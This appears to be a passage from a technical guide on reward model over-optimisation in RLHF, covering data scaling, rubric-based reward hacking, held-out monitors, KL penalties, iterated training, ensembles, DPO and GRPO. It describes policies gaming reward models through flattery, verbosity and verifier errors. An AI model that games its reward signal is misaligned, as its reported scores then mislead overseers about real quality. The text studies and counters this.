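Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and made 300 pairs of responses to each. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They added whole prompts at a time, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to all 1,000.

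They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised against each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the peak average gold reward. They then tested whether these peaks followed a straight line when plotted against √ln M, ln M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each line explains, for the experiment that reweights existing responses. Best-of-n gave similar results.

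| Proxy | Labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly doesn't grow in proportion to M or even to √M. Whether it follows √ln M or ln M is much less certain. Statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but couldn't separate the two at 0.6 billion parameters, where ln M fitted the noisy data very slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

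The two fits diverge at larger numbers of comparisons. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √ln M predicts a gain equal to 59% of the rise between 600 and 300,000, while ln M predicts 74%. These fits are not a sound basis for choosing between budgets of that size.

The fits also show little sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. About three of the ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies were trained on that many or fewer, and the fit would not have been so close if the curve had started flat. The base models were much newer than those Gao and colleagues used, which may explain the difference. Aouad and colleagues also checked the gold rewards on four prompts and found that all four distributions were lopsided rather than normal, so the pattern seems to hold even when the theory's main assumption is violated.

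The experiment by Aouad and colleagues has three limits. They trained no policy, whereas PPO can move a policy towards responses that the starting model would rarely have written. They also used no human labels. Finally, they stopped searching for the peak at 8,192 responses, a KL of about 8 nats. If the best proxies were still improving at that point, the experiment understated their peaks and made the returns on data look smaller than they are.

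### What a hundredfold increase buys

If the gain is proportional to √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, then increasing M from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the gain by 29%, because √(11.5/6.9) is about 1.29. Increasing M again to 10 million raises the gain by another 18%. At a dollar per comparison, the first increase would cost $99,000 and the second $9.9 million.

The percentages depend on how much the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the upper bound by 58%. Additional data helps more when each comparison applies to fewer prompts, because the developer starts with little useful information about each prompt. A company building an assistant for one narrow task will therefore probably reach diminishing returns with fewer comparisons than one building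 a general assistant.

More data also justifies slightly more optimisation. The theory suggests raising K in step with ln M, so a hundredfold increase in comparisons supports another 4.6 nats of KL. For best-of-n, that means sampling about a hundred times as many responses. PPO uses KL less efficiently, so 4.6 nats is not a sensible allowance for a PPO run.

The law describes only the best gain that a given amount of data can support, so a developer still needs curves like those from Gao and colleagues to see how quality falls after the peak.

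### More prompts for the policy

Developers can also collect more prompts, which need no labels, for the reinforcement learning stage, but this seems to help much less. *Does RLHF Scale?* collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as training went on. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores in maths and coding rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising.

Adding more prompts can even make results worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a method for selecting training prompts and varied the share of newly collected data in the run. Raising that share from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered overall performance. The paper concludes that good prompts are scarce and that adding weaker ones doesn't help.

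*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a likely cause. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data received misleading scores, which often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made it collapse. The RLHF stage therefore used only prompts from the reward model's own dataset. It also left out maths prompts, which had lowered the score by 2% on a test made from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition.

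New prompts help a reward model because each one comes with new judgements from labellers. In the reinforcement learning stage, responses to a new prompt are scored only by the existing reward model, whose scores may be wrong if the prompt is unlike those it was trained on. A developer who finds a good source of new prompts should probably have labellers compare responses to some of them before training the policy on the rest.

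### Larger policies gain less

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner, although one might expect it to be better at finding a reward model's weaknesses. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. These results held with both a 12-million-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

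The larger policy also moved more slowly, reaching a lower KL after the same number of training steps. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that a larger policy is mainly better at imitating the human demonstrations, so it would begin RLHF from a better position without being any better at optimisation. They tested only two sizes, so they couldn't say whether there was a trend.

*Does RLHF Scale?* extends the comparison to policies between 9 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank with policy size when the researchers used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the decline can't be due only to the largest policy being bigger than its reward model. The benchmarks may explain part of the decline, because a policy that already answers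 most questions correctly has less room to improve.

More recently, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied exploitation of a different kind of reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical questions, each with a checklist of things a good answer should contain. A verifier model decided which items the answer satisfied, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of satisfied items. Three stronger models from different companies checked the verifier's decisions.

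The researchers measured what share of the items the policy had just begun to get credit for were rejected by all three checkers. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share was about 39% early in training and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The increase was about the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies exploit a reward model about as much as smaller ones do, although the two studies measure exploitation quite differently.

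Changing the verifier had a far greater effect than changing the policy. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the checkers on 92% of medical items, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrongly credited items stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

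A better verifier couldn't make up for a poor checklist, though. After training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained policy, but judges who ignored it preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise.

### Reward models that write their verdicts

Many newer reward models, including the story judges that Raychev and colleagues trained, write a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each one. Their October 2026 study covered judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. They varied the judge's size with a 4-billion-parameter policy and the policy's size with a 4-billion-parameter judge, rather than testing every combination. This gave eight pairs of sizes, each with one judge that wrote only a verdict and one that reasoned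 first.

The 32-billion-parameter gold judge compared stories from different points in every run, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. They then fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best ratings. It gives these gains:

| Kind of judge | Elo per doubling of the policy | Elo per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasons first | 119 | 116 |

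Both effects are large, since a 176-point lead means winning about 73% of comparisons and a 116-point lead means winning about 66%. But the ratings measure how good the finished policy is, not how much RLHF improved it. A larger policy usually writes better stories before training, and the policy column includes that advantage, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that larger policies gain less from RLHF.

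A larger policy raises the cost of every response, whereas a larger judge adds cost only during training. For a widely used assistant, enlarging the judge is therefore likely to be the cheaper way to gain a given number of points. Larger judges continued to produce gains even after the judge was larger than the policy. With verdict-only judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1549 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

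Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one produced a policy that peaked at 1507, compared with 1451 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The 56-point difference may well be chance. Raychev and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their 95% intervals for the gaps in peak rating between the two kinds of judge all span more than 130 points. The gains per doubling are also uncertain, because the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs. The gold judge's preferences may also have affected the ratings.

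A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, yet verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight pairs. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy. This counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal loss are equally robust, at least for judges that write their verdicts. Developers who choose a larger or longer-trained judge should test it by training a policy with it.

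Policy size also affected when quality peaked. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect, but they measured distance in KL, and Raychev and colleagues don't consider their own KL records reliable enough for that comparison. A developer can't assume that the right number of steps for a small policy will suit a larger one.

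In one test, Raychev and colleagues divided a fixed total of 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge. With a verdict-only judge, the average rating was 1645 when the policy had 8 billion parameters and the judge had 4 billion, compared with 1513 for the reverse. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the rating was higher when the judge had the larger share, at 1488 compared with 1402.

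## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation during training

The reward curve alone doesn't show whether a run is still improving, so a developer needs a second way to evaluate the policy. Using another reward model is the cheapest option, and having people compare saved versions of the policy is the most reliable. If the second evaluation shows a problem, the best-supported remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, though stopping earlier costs nothing.

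### A second reward model

To test for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their existing static comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and used the other as a held-out check. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. The held-out model's score is more trustworthy because the policy never trained against it.

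They repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. The scores eventually diverged in both versions, and policies that had trained for a long time against small reward models scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter held-out model.

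Larger held-out reward models also showed bigger differences between good and bad policies. A developer who trains against a small reward model to save computation should therefore consider a larger one as the monitor. The monitor only has to score a sample of responses at each checkpoint.

To put the reward models on a common scale, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on the same few thousand held-out samples. This removes a constant offset, but if one model's scores are more spread out, the two curves will separate from the start even without exploitation. A gap that opens after a long period of agreement is therefore better evidence of over-optimisation than one that grows steadily from the first step.

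The 150,000-sample figure is not a safe limit for other runs. These policies generated at most 32 tokens per response, and a different reward model or learning rate would change the point at which the scores diverge.

### Errors that both reward models share

Suppose that training raises a policy's real quality by 0.5 points. The policy also exploits two errors, one that adds 0.6 points to the scores from both the training and held-out reward models, and one that adds 0.4 points to the training score alone. The training score then rises by 1.5 points and the held-out score by 1.1. The gap of 0.4 reveals the second error, but a developer who relies on the held-out score will still think that the policy has improved more than twice as much as it has. If the policy exploits only the shared error, both scores will rise by 1.1 points and there will be no gap.

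The two reward models are likely to share errors when both halves of the data come from the same people following the same instructions. For example, both could learn the crowdworkers' liking for broken web links. Bai and colleagues call their test inconclusive for this reason.

A developer can make the held-out model more independent. Splitting the data by labeller instead of at random would expose the habits of individual labellers, and building the held-out model on a different pretrained model would expose some errors that come from pretraining. Neither change will catch a mistake that nearly all the labellers make.

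Average scores can also hide problems among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had. Every 300 training steps, they compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen prompts. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. It rose again whenever the policy had moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds of training where the average scores were fairly close. A developer without a gold model could compare the score distributions of the training and held-out reward models in the same way.

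Reading the top-scoring responses also helps detect over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks among the surface features that policies commonly exploit, and a reader can easily spot most of these after a few dozen examples.

### People comparing snapshots

The stronger test is to save snapshots of the policy during training and have people compare their outputs. People don't share the reward model's errors, except for those the labellers also make.

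Bai and colleagues did this for their final online models, whose Elo scores from crowdworkers fell well short of the reward model's predictions. To locate the shortfall, they calculated the improvement in four ways:

1. from the reward model's scores on held-out prompts, where the policy writes only the last response
2. from the reward model's average scores on the conversations that crowdworkers actually had with the snapshots
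3. from the reward model's choice of winner in each of those crowdworker comparisons, ignoring the size of the gap
4. from the crowdworkers' own choices.

The first two use the same reward model, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. A difference between the second and third means that the reward model's score gaps are the wrong size. The third and fourth use the same conversations and count only which response wins, so any difference between them means that the reward model and the crowdworkers rank responses differently.

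The change of conversations explained a significant part of the shortfall, while using choices instead of scores made little difference. A developer who assumed that the whole shortfall was over-optimisation might therefore stop a healthy run. Training on prompts that resemble real conversations would be a better response to the part caused by the change of conversations, and collecting new labels would be a better response to over-optimisation.

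Checking snapshots for a serious problem takes far fewer labels than tracing a whole curve. Suppose the reward model scores a late snapshot one point above an early one, which predicts that people will choose the late one 73% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. If people choose the late snapshot only 55% of the time, the reward model is clearly overrating it, although the policy has probably still improved. If they choose it 42% of the time, the policy has probably got worse.

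Bai and colleagues also tracked a measure that needs no new labels or responses. On held-out comparisons, they checked how often the policy gave a higher average log-probability per token to the response people had preferred. This accuracy stayed below the reward model's, which may mean the policy had more to learn. It didn't improve at all on the harmlessness comparisons, and the researchers suspect they had used too many helpfulness prompts. The measure can show when training neglects one goal, but it only tests the policy on existing responses.

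### Stopping early

A developer with a trustworthy second judge can save checkpoints throughout the run and keep the one that the judge rates highest. Without one, the over-optimisation formula at least suggests which mistake is cheaper. For reinforcement learning, a run that stops at x times the best distance keeps this share of the peak gain:

x(1 − ln x)

| Distance as a share of the best distance | Share of the peak gain kept |
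|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best distance is about as bad as going to twice that distance. Without a KL penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the same comparison holds approximately for steps. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should usually stop early.

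Early stopping cannot fix a policy that is over-optimised for one goal and under-optimised for another. Earlier checkpoints of Anthropic's over-cautious policies might have recommended therapy less often, but they would also have been less helpful.

### What the KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would.

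The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. A developer watching only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift from the starting model, and they couldn't explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

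In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, human ratings were better with a small KL penalty than with none. The penalty itself may have improved the ratings, or it may only have kept the policy from passing its peak, since an unpenalised policy moves further from its starting point in the same number of training steps. In the second case, stopping the unpenalised run sooner might have produced the same ratings. Only a comparison at equal KL would distinguish the two explanations.

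Other runs show that a penalty doesn't reliably prevent failure. The two summarisation runs that failed for Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues had a fairly large coefficient of 0.05, but the reward model's scores more than offset the penalty. Wolf and colleagues used a tiny coefficient of 0.0001, and their first-round policies ended with negative gold scores once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats.

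The choice between a penalty and early stopping is partly a matter of convenience. A penalty works automatically, but the developer must guess its strength before the run. With early stopping, the developer can save checkpoints during the run and choose one afterwards.

### Very high rewards at almost no KL

There is also a theoretical objection to relying on the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and having no better true quality. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

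The policy can raise its average score by writing a few responses with enormous scores and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose the starting model writes a response whose reward-model error is above t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two ways to raise the average score by at least 10 points.

| Error in the rare responses | How often the starting model writes them | How often the policy writes them | KL (nats) |
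|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |

The second policy is much closer to the starting model because it needs fewer of the rare responses. Both policies leave at least 99% of the output unchanged, so users would notice almost no improvement. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require at least 50 nats of KL divergence from the starting model.

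Real reward models don't seem to behave this badly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence by about 13 nats and its average reward by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

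Kwa and colleagues' theory also implies that weakening the penalty should keep improving the policy when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors do depend on quality, and give an example of how this could happen.

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but on middling ones it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. The very highest scores still go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors, because errors with that spread produce extreme scores more often than true quality does. As a developer selects for ever higher scores, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to what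 it was before selection.

Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, since no response can then have an enormous score. But a cap can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap gave huge and moderate losses the same reward. A cap is less risky for chat responses, but it does little about errors that depend on a response's quality.

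### Fresh comparisons of the current policy

Stopping and penalties limit how much the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. New comparisons can correct those errors. Bai and colleagues thought their reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had seen few excellent responses, so they used their best policies to supply more:

1. They trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses.
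2. They added these comparisons to the existing data and trained new reward models on the mixture.
3. They trained new policies against the new reward models, instead of continuing with the old policies, and repeated the process roughly once a week.

To keep the new data varied, they gave crowdworkers several model snapshots at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

In their controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on a mixture of all three tranches, with about 15,000 comparisons from each. But a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, and the test can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of data from the weekly policies. The test also didn't measure whether the preferred policy had over-optimised less.

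### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much repeated rounds should help. Suppose that a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a fresh reward model before each one. A single round covers a distance of d/k, so its gain is

(d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) = (d/k)(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

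The last term, b d ln k, is the improvement over a single run of the same length. Each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve, before the reward model's errors have had much effect. With the invented coefficients from earlier (a = 0.6 and b = 0.2) and a distance of 7.4, the predictions are as follows.

| Rounds | Predicted gold reward | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | – |
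| 2 | 2.50 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.53 | 0.43 |

The derivation assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL grew in their runs. They expected the prediction to fail for large k, because the formula is unreliable at very small distances.

The first assumption looks doubtful. The initial slope in a round can't exceed 1.41 times the standard deviation of the scores at the start. Earlier training usually makes responses more alike, so the coefficient *a* should fall. Adding each round's data to the previous round's should make the reward model more robust, which would lower *b*. If both coefficients changed, the improvement could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

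Taken literally, the formula also implies that four rounds, each run to its own peak, would produce four times the gain of a single run. That seems far too high, because the policy would already have made the easy improvements in earlier rounds.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, mostly using 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every version with eight random seeds.

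Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds. This pattern is consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula, which also predicts smaller gains from each additional round, but many other formulas would predict the same.

The choice of data made a large difference. All of these versions restarted the policy from the original supervised model:

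- Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats.
- Taking a sample from every round, with the total held constant, did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons.
- Using only the newest comparisons still did much better than the first round had.

The last two results support Anthropic's controlled test, since the reward models were trained on no more comparisons than in the first round. Keeping the data from every round probably helps partly because there is more of it, as the reward model had four times as much data by the fourth round. With only 1,000 comparisons per round, extra data was likely to be unusually valuable. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons should expect less from adding a few thousand more, unless the new ones cover responses that the old data lacks.

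The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. Policies that continued this way over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, since a policy that writes nearly the same thing every time leaves reinforcement learning few different outputs to choose between. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better and led to steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly still didn't recover.

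This fits poorly with the b d ln k prediction, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, but the experiment isn't a fair test of it. The prediction also assumes many short rounds, each ending before serious damage, while these rounds were long enough for the first to go far past its peak. A developer who wants to continue from the previous policy should therefore stop each round early. Restarting every time leaves room to overshoot, but the whole distance has to be repeated in every round.

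### Ensembles

Fresh labels cost money, so researchers have also tried to make better use of the labels they have. One method is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately so that each makes some errors of its own. There are several ways to combine their scores. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the moon prompt, one of which contains an invented quotation from an astronaut.

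| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the invented quotation | 2.0, 1.8, −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The invented quotation has the higher average score because two of the three reward models rate it highly, but the accurate answer has the higher minimum score. Worst-case optimisation uses the minimum as the reward, so the policy has to score well on every reward model. This fails if all three models rate the quotation highly, and it can also discourage a good answer that one model underrates.

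The usual references are two papers from 2024. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, proposes combining ensembles with this kind of cautious optimisation. Wolf and colleagues report that simply averaging the scores brought little improvement in that paper. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

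Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models' scores or their weights did no better than using the newest reward model alone, and did worse than training one reward model on all the data. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and worst-case optimisation both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of the reward model trained on all the data.

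Even the larger of these models is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue. An ensemble of k reward models also needs k times as much computation to score each response. Averaging the models' weights avoids the extra computation, but it produces only one score, so developers can't see where the original models disagree. That disagreement is useful for monitoring even if the developer trains against only one of the models, because the responses they disagree on are good candidates for human labels.

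### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

A more recent approach updates the reward model continually during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of its response. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token before making its prediction. R2M uses them because they change as the policy changes, which could help the reward model adjust.

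For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and the reward model scores them. A small added component combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the text, giving the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, the reward model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in every group, treating the highest as preferred. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group, since they tend to bunch together late in training. The reward model's updates change only the added component and the final scoring layer, which keeps the extra computation low.

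The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt and so needs no value model. These are results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, after a correction for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Frozen reward model with extra training beforehand | 30.5% |
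| Reward model with only its scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

The noise result suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy's answers were shorter than those of the policy trained with a frozen reward model, so length doesn't explain its wins.

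R2M uses no new human labels, however. If the reward model gives its highest score to an answer with a made-up link, its next update will treat that answer as the preferred one. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots, and R2M seems vulnerable to this. Reward and KL divergence both rose further with R2M than in ordinary training, but they also rise during over-optimisation. The benchmark results suggest real improvement, but a developer using R2M would still need people, or a judge not used in training, to determine when to stop.

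### A guide for a run in progress

| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward model's score pulls away from the held-out one's | The policy is exploiting errors of one reward model | Have people compare snapshots from before and after the split | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then use a larger reward model or more data |
| Both scores rise, but people don't prefer the later snapshot | Shared errors, or prompts unlike real conversations | Run the reward model on the conversations that people judged | New labels with clearer instructions, or more realistic prompts |
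| Average scores agree, but the top-scoring responses are poor | Too few comparisons of high-scoring responses | Compare whole score distributions and read the top responses | Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses |
| Average reward jumps while KL barely moves | A few responses with extreme scores | Plot the scores and inspect the largest | Cap the reward and have people label those responses |
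| A new round brings no improvement | The round began from an over-optimised policy with little variety | Measure entropy and try a short run from the original starting model | Restart from the original starting model and keep all the comparisons |

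## Comparing cheaper preference methods with the full pipeline

PPO usually keeps four models in memory and generates text throughout training. Other methods reduce the memory or computation required. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward model but drops the value model. Low-rank adapters keep every model but train only a small set of added weights.

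The table applies the earlier rule of thumb (16 bytes for each trained parameter, 2 for each frozen one) to models with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory | Generates text in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Starting model, reward model | 252 GB | Yes |
| GRPO | Policy | Starting model, reward model | 140 GB | Yes, several responses per prompt |
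| DPO | Policy | Starting model | 126 GB | No |
| PPO with adapters | Adapters on the policy and value model | All four full networks | About 56 GB | Yes |

DPO can still over-optimise, and carefully tuned PPO has beaten it in several studies. Which method wins often depends on the starting model, the tuning and the checkpoints researchers choose to compare.

### DPO's loss in three steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the same objective as PPO, which is reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

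1. **Write down the best policy.** For a reward r, the policy that maximises this objective gives each response the probability π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here π₀ is the starting model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would take a sum over every possible response, so the formula is of little direct use.
2. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. The first term is called the implicit reward. It is high for responses that the policy has made more probable than the starting model did.
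3. **Put this into the Bradley-Terry rule.** The rule uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β ln Z, so it cancels.

If labellers preferred A to B, the loss is

L = ln(1 + exp(−z)), where z = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. Minimising it trains a reward model and a policy at once, because they are the same network.

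The derivation describes the optimal policy, which a real training run may not reach. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when one of DPO's implicit assumptions fails, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective no longer minimises the DPO loss.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose the starting model answers the moon prompt with A (the three astronauts) 40% of the time, B (lunar orbit) 40% of the time, and something else 20% of the time. A labeller prefers A, and β is 0.1.

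| | A | B | Anything else | z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.110 | 0.640 |
| Policy 2 | 6% | 2% | 92% | 0.110 | 0.640 |

For policy 1, the implicit reward of A is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.041 and that of B is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.069. The gap of 0.110 implies a 52.7% chance that a labeller will choose A. The next update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight of β times 47.3%, the predicted chance of the wrong choice, B. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

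A small β requires a large change in the model. At β = 0.1, the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for the gap to reach one point, which predicts a 73% preference for A. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens beyond that point. Most pairs have only one label, so the data rarely include a conflicting label that would limit the gap.

The problem is worse with policy 2, which writes A or B only 8% of the time but has the same loss as policy 1, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The other 92% of its responses could be excellent explanations or lists of unrelated requests. PPO would sample those responses and score them with the reward model. Its KL penalty would also favour policy 1, which is 0.10 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.23 for policy 2.

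### Doing without a value model

GRPO replaces the value model's predictions with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, the reward model scores each one, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If four responses to the moon prompt score 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't separate the good parts of an answer from the bad. PPO uses its value model to estimate an advantage for each token, though these estimates can be inaccurate.

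REINFORCE-style methods are simpler still. They reinforce each response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In RLOO, the baseline is the average score of the other responses to the prompt, so the first response above gets an advantage of 1.5 − 0.83 = 0.67. However, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, uses a REINFORCE variant that still trains a value model.

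Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the score differences. Two responses that score 1.00 and 1.02 get advantages of −1 and 1, exactly as if they had scored 1 and 2. This avoids the weak training signal that Razin and colleagues warned about when a reward model gives all responses nearly the same score. But a difference of 0.02 may be just noise, and GRPO gives it full weight. When all the scores in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

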